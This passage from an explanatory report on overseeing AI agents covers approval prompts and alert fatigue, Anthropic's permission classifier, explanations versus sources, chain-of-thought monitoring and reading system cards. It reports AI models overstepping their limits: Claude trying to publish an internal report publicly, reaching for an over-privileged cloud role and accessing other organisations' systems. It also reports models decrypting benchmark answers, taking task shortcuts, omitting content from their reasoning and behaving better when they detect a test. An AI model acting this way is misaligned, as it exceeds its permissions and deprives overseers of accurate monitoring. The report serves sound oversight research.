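| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. So they were a poor backup, at least when every command needed their approval.

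Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. This pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary work. Anthropic was studying its own product, and published the results to justify a decision about it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe the same weakness in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish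 the task. People probably refuse dangerous commands more often on their own projects, but Anthropic's study can't show how much more often.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study alone can't show how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. Combining that with the testers' 86.4% approval rate for dangerous commands gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.5, which is a very strong bias towards approval. These estimates are rough because the two percentages come from different people doing different work.

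These figures suggest that if a manager simply told reviewers to be more suspicious, and d′ stayed at 0.8, a reviewer who refused half of the dangerous commands would also refuse about 22% of the harmless ones. The charity's agent would then have nearly 90 harmless commands blocked every day.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

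This evidence comes from real work, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. If users were already choosing that way in May, manual sessions would have contained more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. They depend, too, on a model's judgement of what counts as harm and what the user wanted.

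Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the classifier in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that, when requests were deliberately ambiguous, it missed most actions that went too far.

The results are strong evidence against relying on a person to approve everything, but weaker evidence of how well this classifier would do instead. The fall from 17% to 5% fits what happened with browser warnings, and the gap between people and the classifier is so large that the testers' low stakes are unlikely to explain all of it. The results don't show how well a careful person would do when making a few important decisions a day.

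### Fewer requests

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If an organisation cut the number of prompts and changed nothing else, its reviewers might still approve most dangerous commands.

Yan's experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group had an automated reviewer that let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven. There was no sign that fewer prompts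 made people more careful, but the decisions took only about two minutes in total, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were ones the tasks didn't call for. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, and rare problems are easier to miss, as in the image searches.

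Programmers get frequent approval prompts, and these are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, which is the kind of prompt that gives people the least information.

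People who find approval prompts unbearable turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A strict approval rule can therefore result in less oversight than a moderate one, unless it also stops people from bypassing the prompts.

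A rough calculation shows how extra prompts reduce the value of the important ones. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to answer and a harmful action loses 600 minutes. If the reviewer refuses 17% of harmful actions, asking her saves time on average only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 600. If fatigue reduces her refusals to 5%, the chance has to be above about 1 in 180. Counting the time lost when she refuses harmless actions by mistake would raise both thresholds.

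Designers can remove many prompts without asking anyone to trust the agent more, for example by running it in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox protects people only if it is set up correctly, though. In auto mode, Claude Code can also read files, and edit files within the project folder, without consulting the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that users can review those edits afterwards through version control, which keeps a history of changes. The charity could likewise let its agent open records and save drafts without asking, since a person can undo a bad draft.

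Software can also save a person's answers, provided each one applies only to a narrow set of later requests. Yan suggests that after a person approves several messages to the same recipient, the software could offer a rule allowing messages to that recipient while still asking about new recipients. The timing of a request also matters. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about something else. People quickly dismissed alerts like that.

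### A plan or a single command

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language while it is still easy to change course. A person can also often tell whether a plan is what they wanted, even if they couldn't judge the commands that carry it out.

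The two rejection rates don't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan when she prefers another approach or has thought of something to add. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans, so nobody knows whether its testers would have refused more than 13.6% of them.

Reviewing commands one at a time has a different weakness, because several harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. Suppose the charity's agent asks to copy a list of tenants' addresses into a folder, and an hour later asks to share that folder with a contractor. The reviewer might reasonably approve each request, and only someone who remembered the first would notice that the second gives the contractor every tenant's address.

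But a plan can't cover what the agent decides to do when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier blocked both attempts. A person could have approved a sensible plan for either task without foreseeing the problem.

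It therefore makes sense to ask a person about the plan, and again if the agent departs from it or is about to do something irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. But people might prefer checkpoints without catching more mistakes at them.

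### What to refuse without asking

A fixed refusal doesn't depend on anybody's attention, so it works as well on the four-hundredth request as on the first. Claude Code has some rules that block an action in every mode. In auto mode, its classifier also never approves sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

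Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Only 23.4% would never let it delete files, which is reasonable because many deletions are harmless.

But people often put off decisions they could make in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions beyond the assigned tasks, they approved 66.8% of them. Their blocking rate for those actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had set no rules and were asked to approve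 each action individually (confidence interval 8 to 32).

None of the tasks required the assistant to read private data, so a "never" rule would have prevented every unwanted reading without hindering the work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". Yan also found 56 cases in which someone had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action and was later asked to approve it. They approved 24 of those requests. An "ask" rule is less cautious than it looks, because it leaves the decision to someone who may be busy and inclined to agree.

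The "never" rules in the experiment, which refused actions outright, also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Such rules suit actions that are rarely needed and hard to undo, and a person should still be able to take those actions herself. The charity could stop its agent from deleting a tenancy record or sending a tenant's file outside the organisation, and leave staff to do either by hand when necessary.

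Some actions fall between those that need no approval and those the software always refuses, and these deserve a person's full attention. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Anthropic was more open about the trade-off in a March post, when the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. It wrote that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

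Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto, a software company, says he uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when Claude works on live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous deletion commands, and one reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose and published these accounts, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it prevents harm.

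### Signs that approval has become a formality

Reviewers' own accounts are not a reliable measure of how carefully they read prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% admitted approving by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The real figures are probably worse, because people tend to describe themselves favorably. Reviewers' sense of control is also an unreliable guide, since Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, although one arrangement blocked far fewer unwanted actions.

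Behaviour is more informative. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that an override isn't the same as inattention, and advises managers to look at the number of alerts, how useful they were, response times, people's reasons for overriding and what happened afterwards. Response time is easy to record. In Akhawe and Felt's study, 47% of the people who clicked past an identity warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. A one-second approval of a familiar request to open a record is not a concern, but nobody can read a long command or an email to a tenant in that time.

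Comparing responses to different kinds of request also helps. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. If the charity's reviewer spends as long on requests to open a record as on requests to email a tenant, and approves both at the same rate, she may not be distinguishing between them. The manager should also look at how her refusals change during the day and whether she has started to create blanket permissions.

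The most direct test is to plant requests that the reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did. The charity might, for example, plant a request to email a tenant's file to an unknown address. At one a week, reaching the 50 suggested for planted letters would take almost a year, so the manager might pool several reviewers' results. If the reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the first thing to change is the number of prompts, currently 400 a day.

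## Using a model's explanations and visible reasoning

An AI often explains its own drafts and requests. Suppose the housing charity's drafting tool adds a note to a letter saying that the tenant has 14 days to reply because clause 7 of her agreement sets that period. Under a verification-first rule, the reviewer may not approve the letter based on the note alone. Whether the reviewer should also ignore the note depends on whether it makes the letter easier to check.

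### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's reasons for its answer about a passage requires reading the passage. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance only when checking them is much easier than solving the problem.

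The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the path had no clear effect on over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

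People who read the path as written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it as a highlighted line, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the line turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each right answer also reduced over-reliance, which supports the idea that people check more when a mistake affects them.

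The maze experiments make explanations look more useful than they usually are, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that most real explanations have no such flaw to find, and that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They classified 29 experimental results by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanation. Such a neat split is suspicious because Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves after the results were published, but it fits the maze experiments.

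Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether the person can check the answer. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and a common objection to explanations is that many aren't. If clause 7 does give the tenant 14 days, the deadline is right even if the model guessed it and found the clause afterwards. A complete list of a model's numerical weights would be faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone check a letter.

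A verifiable explanation can make even a bad AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images correctly only 10% of the time but lets people see when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept those correct answers, do the rest herself, and be right 82% of the time. She would have to check ten answers on average to find a correct one, so the gain might not be worth her time.

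Often, checking a model's explanation can confirm its answer but not refute it. If a proposed path out of a maze goes through a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. If a model's note cites clause 7 for the 14-day deadline in a letter, and clause 7 is about repairs, the note is wrong but the deadline may still be right. A reviewer who rejects the letter for that reason alone may be discarding sound work. To know whether the deadline is right, she has to find it herself.

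In Lijo's model of checking, a useful note reduces κ, the average time it takes to find an error. If a clause number cuts κ from 5 minutes to 1, the best checking time at the charity's error rate of 5% falls from 8.9 minutes to 3.4, which fits within the 4.5 minutes the reviewer has for each letter. At those checking times, the share of letters that go out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. These figures assume the note helps with every kind of error, but a clause number helps only with errors about what the clause contains.

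In the same model, a note that is merely persuasive does harm. If it leads her to think that 2.5% of letters contain an error when 5% do, she reads for 5.4 minutes and lets errors through at twice the best achievable rate.

### Explanations persuade, while sources help people discriminate

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots write by default. They asked 308 Americans eight two-choice factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's, with d′ and c calculated from those percentages.

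| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers probably looked more plausible.

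Explanations made people more willing to accept whatever Theta answered. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose by nearly 0.5) and barely changed their overall willingness to accept answers (c). Explanations also reduced how often people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65% when the answer came alone to 28%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

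Persuasion can help, since people often reject good advice, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. By the percentages in the table, explanations alone would produce more right answers than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. But at that accuracy, someone who accepted every answer would do better than either group. An overseer's job is to catch the wrong answers, and sources were clearly better for those.

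It is less clear how the sources helped. People clicked at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had links. Some wrote that they changed their answer when a source contradicted Theta, while others said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, but a model that invents its sources might gain the same credibility without giving people anything to check.

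People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. This evidence is weaker because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

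None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was an excellent reason to reject the answer. The absence of a contradiction was little evidence that the answer was right. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a quarter of its explanations for wrong answers contradict themselves, finding no contradiction lowers the chance that an answer is wrong only from 10% to 7.7%.

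### Putting the evidence on the same screen

People open far more of the evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and people could open two documents on the same screen with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third had no real explanation. For each claim, people could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

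Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. They relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, which was almost the same in all three groups.

Explanations therefore had no clear effect on decisions, but they did affect how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Perhaps the explanations saved people work by pointing them to the right passage. They may also have replaced some checking that would have mattered with longer or more misleading documents. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

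One result offers some support for default distrust. People who trusted the AI less used the documents more, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest (r = −0.29), and the researchers measured trust after the task, so reading the documents may have reduced people's trust in the AI. The correlation also comes from a task where checking took one click. Students in Skitka's simulator could check at a glance and often didn't, even when told to.

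The charity could apply this by showing the text of clause 7 beside the letter. The reviewer would still need to know that the text comes from the tenant's agreement. Some of Warren's participants, who couldn't see where the documents came from, treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

### Claims to have checked

AI agents often describe the steps they took, including checks on their own work. *Beyond Accuracy*, which uses language models rather than people as overseers, calls such a description a procedural trace. In one case, an assistant recommended a restaurant called Chateau West to someone who wanted a budget French meal. The longest trace included a statement that the assistant had re-examined the evidence on price and confirmed that the restaurant met the requirement. But the restaurant was in the second most expensive of four price bands, and a reviewer had complained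 about an $80 meal.

False assurances like this didn't fool the overseers, but longer traces made them reject more sound work. When the reviews had no restaurant names, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one, across all five models. The criterion c rose from 0.94 to 1.59, while sensitivity, d′, hardly changed. The most suspicious model was about as confident in its wrongful rejections as in its correct acceptances, so its confidence would not have helped anyone find the errors.

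The detailed trace reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero. If half of all recommendations are wrong, that reduction is worth the extra rejections only when missing an error is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting sound work. At the charity's error rate of 5%, missing an error would have to be nearly 300 times as bad.

Kim's participants became more accepting when they read an explanation, whereas these models became more suspicious when they read a trace. The models were told to verify and were given all the relevant evidence, which may explain the difference, but no person did the restaurant task. In either case, the statement "I checked the price" adds no evidence about the price. An overseer shouldn't approve a recommendation because of that statement, or reject one because the check can't be confirmed.

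### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit whatever led to the answer, so it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its decision. A model might choose 14 days because most letters in its training data give 14 days, then write two paragraphs about the tenant's agreement.

The reasons for distrust are getting stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

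Models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Better models may therefore leave more of their thinking unwritten, even if nobody trains them to hide it.

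Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

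Many overseers can't see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, based on companies' documentation from May 2026, that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning and that several Anthropic models show none by default. A reviewer who reads a summary is one step further from what the model did.

Ignoring written reasoning would still be a mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the advantage as potentially large. An agent's reasoning may reveal that it plans to skip a test or suspects it is being evaluated, even when its actions look normal. In a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several rival laboratories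 called monitoring this reasoning imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

Reasoning that reveals a problem deserves much more weight than reasoning that looks clean. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 1% of tasks. This is visible in its reasoning in 60% of those cases, and its reasoning raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the tasks where it stays within its instructions. A flagged task then has a 55% chance of being a real problem, which easily justifies a person's time. An unflagged task has a 0.4% chance, down from 1%, which is reassuring but doesn't justify skipping the other checks.

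If models get better at leaving things out of their reasoning and the 60% falls to 20%, a flagged task still has a 29% chance of being a real problem. The chance for an unflagged task rises to 0.8%, so clean reasoning gives almost no reassurance. But a person would need to review only about seven tasks in every thousand to find two of the ten problems.

Someone has to read the reasoning to find those seven tasks, and in practice the reader is usually another AI. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five linked conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, and the monitor can itself be too weak to catch the harm. An organisation that relies on monitoring should therefore test the monitor with planted problems, as it would test human reviewers.

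### Reading one explanation

An explanation from Kim's experiment shows how to separate the statements worth checking from the rest. The question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and Theta correctly answered no. The times are rough guesses at how long someone with a browser open would need.

| Statement in the explanation | How to check it | Time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
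| Brazil is the continent's largest country by area and population | Look it up | 15 seconds | None, because it is true whichever answer is right |
| Brazil doesn't have the majority of the continent's people | Compare precise population figures | 1 minute or more | None, because the question is about two-thirds |
| The figures come from "recent estimates" | Impossible, because it names no source | – | None |
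| Brazil has about 213 million people | Open a population page | 30 seconds | High, once checked |
| South America has about 440 million people | Open a second page | 30 seconds | High, once checked |
| 213 million is about 48% of 440 million | Divide | 5 seconds | High, if both figures are right |
| Brazil's share is therefore well below two-thirds | Compare 48% with 67% | 1 second | Settles the question, if the rows above hold |

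The division should come first because it takes five seconds and can expose a wrong answer by itself. This check would have been enough to reject the version of the explanation that answered yes and then gave figures of 213 and 430 million.

The population figures need only a rough check. Two-thirds of 440 million is about 293 million, so the estimate for Brazil would have to be 80 million too low to change the answer. A much smaller error could change the claim about a majority, since Brazil would have just over half the continent's people if the total were 425 million instead of 440 million. A reviewer who distrusts every sentence equally could spend most of her time on that claim, which has no bearing on the question.

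In the version with sources, two of the three links lead to pages about Brazil, and only the last leads to a page about South America's population. Someone who opened the first link and found 213 million there would have confirmed Brazil's population, which is half of what she needed. If Theta had answered yes and invented a total of 300 million for the continent, Brazil's share would have come to 71%. The arithmetic would have been correct, and only the last link would have shown the error.

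## Reading evaluation reports

An evaluation report is harder to check than an explanation of a single answer, because its conclusions rest on thousands of test runs that readers can't see. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it also published a system card, a long document that reports the model's test results and the company's view of its risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the housing charity wanted to run its agent on Fable 5.2, its manager would have little evidence to consult besides the card.

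A system card mixes measurements, interpretations and decisions. The rate at which a model broke a rule in a test is a measurement. The claim that it will rarely break rules in real use is an interpretation, and the judgment that the risk is low enough for release is a decision. There can be many steps between measurement and decision. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) has eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, so a reader may accept every measurement and still reject the decision.

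### Different faults need different checks

A company that wants to sell a model can mislead readers without publishing a false number. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, and finding the gap required access to the private figures, since repeating a test would not have revealed it.

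Honest authors also publish results from faulty tests. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but people have posted some of its answers online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. This isn't visible in a score, so somebody has to read the transcripts. In another set of tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

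A report's conclusion can also be broader than its evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as ruling it out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this evidence concerns AI research, and that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous biology. A reader can spot the leap from AI research to every other field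 without access to the model, by carefully comparing the conclusion with the evidence.

A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators can check for this by running the same task with and without those signs and comparing the results.

A manager who distrusts the whole card does none of this. If she mentally halved every score, she still wouldn't know whether the answers had leaked or what the private estimate was, and she would be less accurate whenever a faulty test had made a model look worse than it is.

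### What an outsider can check about Mythos 5.2

The table sorts some of Anthropic's claims about the model by what it takes to check them. The biology results come from Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which quotes the card at length. The sandbox result comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Claim | What a check needs |
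|---|---|
| In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos | Arithmetic, for the margin of error |
| Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Arithmetic for the comparison, the graders' scores for the averages |
| In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos used files or passwords from outside in 3.1% of scenarios | The model and the scenarios |
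| Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | The transcripts and the model's internal workings |
| Mythos hasn't crossed the higher threshold for biological risk | Judgement |
| The risk from misalignment is low | Judgement |

Readers can calculate that 13 out of 16 is 81%, and that with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%, so small changes between models may mean little. They can't tell from this calculation whether the participants were right about what they could have done alone. The participants may have been wrong, given the earlier finding that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

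When a claim rests on judgement, the reader needs to ask instead what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what number would have crossed it. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He rejects Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research.

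More access doesn't necessarily settle such disputes. METR saw a private version of the August Risk Report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The card for Mythos 5.2 also includes an outside assessment by METR (2026), which tested an early version and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on one programming task and on information from Anthropic, which also had the opportunity to edit METR's summary. METR signed off on the final text. In its similar assessment of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) adds that it did not set out to verify claims about compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. METR's involvement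 therefore does not mean that anybody has audited the card, but its assessment is still an outside test of the model and worth a manager's attention.

### When the model suspects a test

In tests by AISI, the UK institute, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may have considered this without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test could behave exactly as it otherwise would. But the figure limits what good behaviour in a test can prove about how a model behaves outside one.

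If a laboratory runs 500 tests and sees no bad behaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.6%, provided the model behaves the same way in real use. But if the model always behaves well when it detects signs of a test, and it detects them in 96% of the runs, only the other 20 runs are informative about real use. At the same confidence level, 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

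The 43% in the table measures something narrower than AISI's figure. Anthropic examined signals inside the model, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures for earlier models as 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that the card contains almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader knows to be less confident in the alignment results but not how much less.

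*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is a rough early attempt by outsiders to measure the effect. Models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But if something similar happens in Anthropic's tests, a published rate of 7% for Fable 5.2 could correspond to a real rate of 34%, while a published rate for Fable 5.1 would need almost no correction, so readers could not apply the same discount to both models.

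Ordinary use of a model provides evidence that doesn't depend on a test, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophic sabotage. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

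### Checks that found something

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Using the published figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest that the decline should slow. METR could do this without access to the models because OpenAI had published the figures, just as Lijo could reproduce the slowdown in METR's developer trial because METR had published its data. A calculation like this can't show whether the company recorded its losses correctly or left any models out, but it gives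 readers a specific number to debate.

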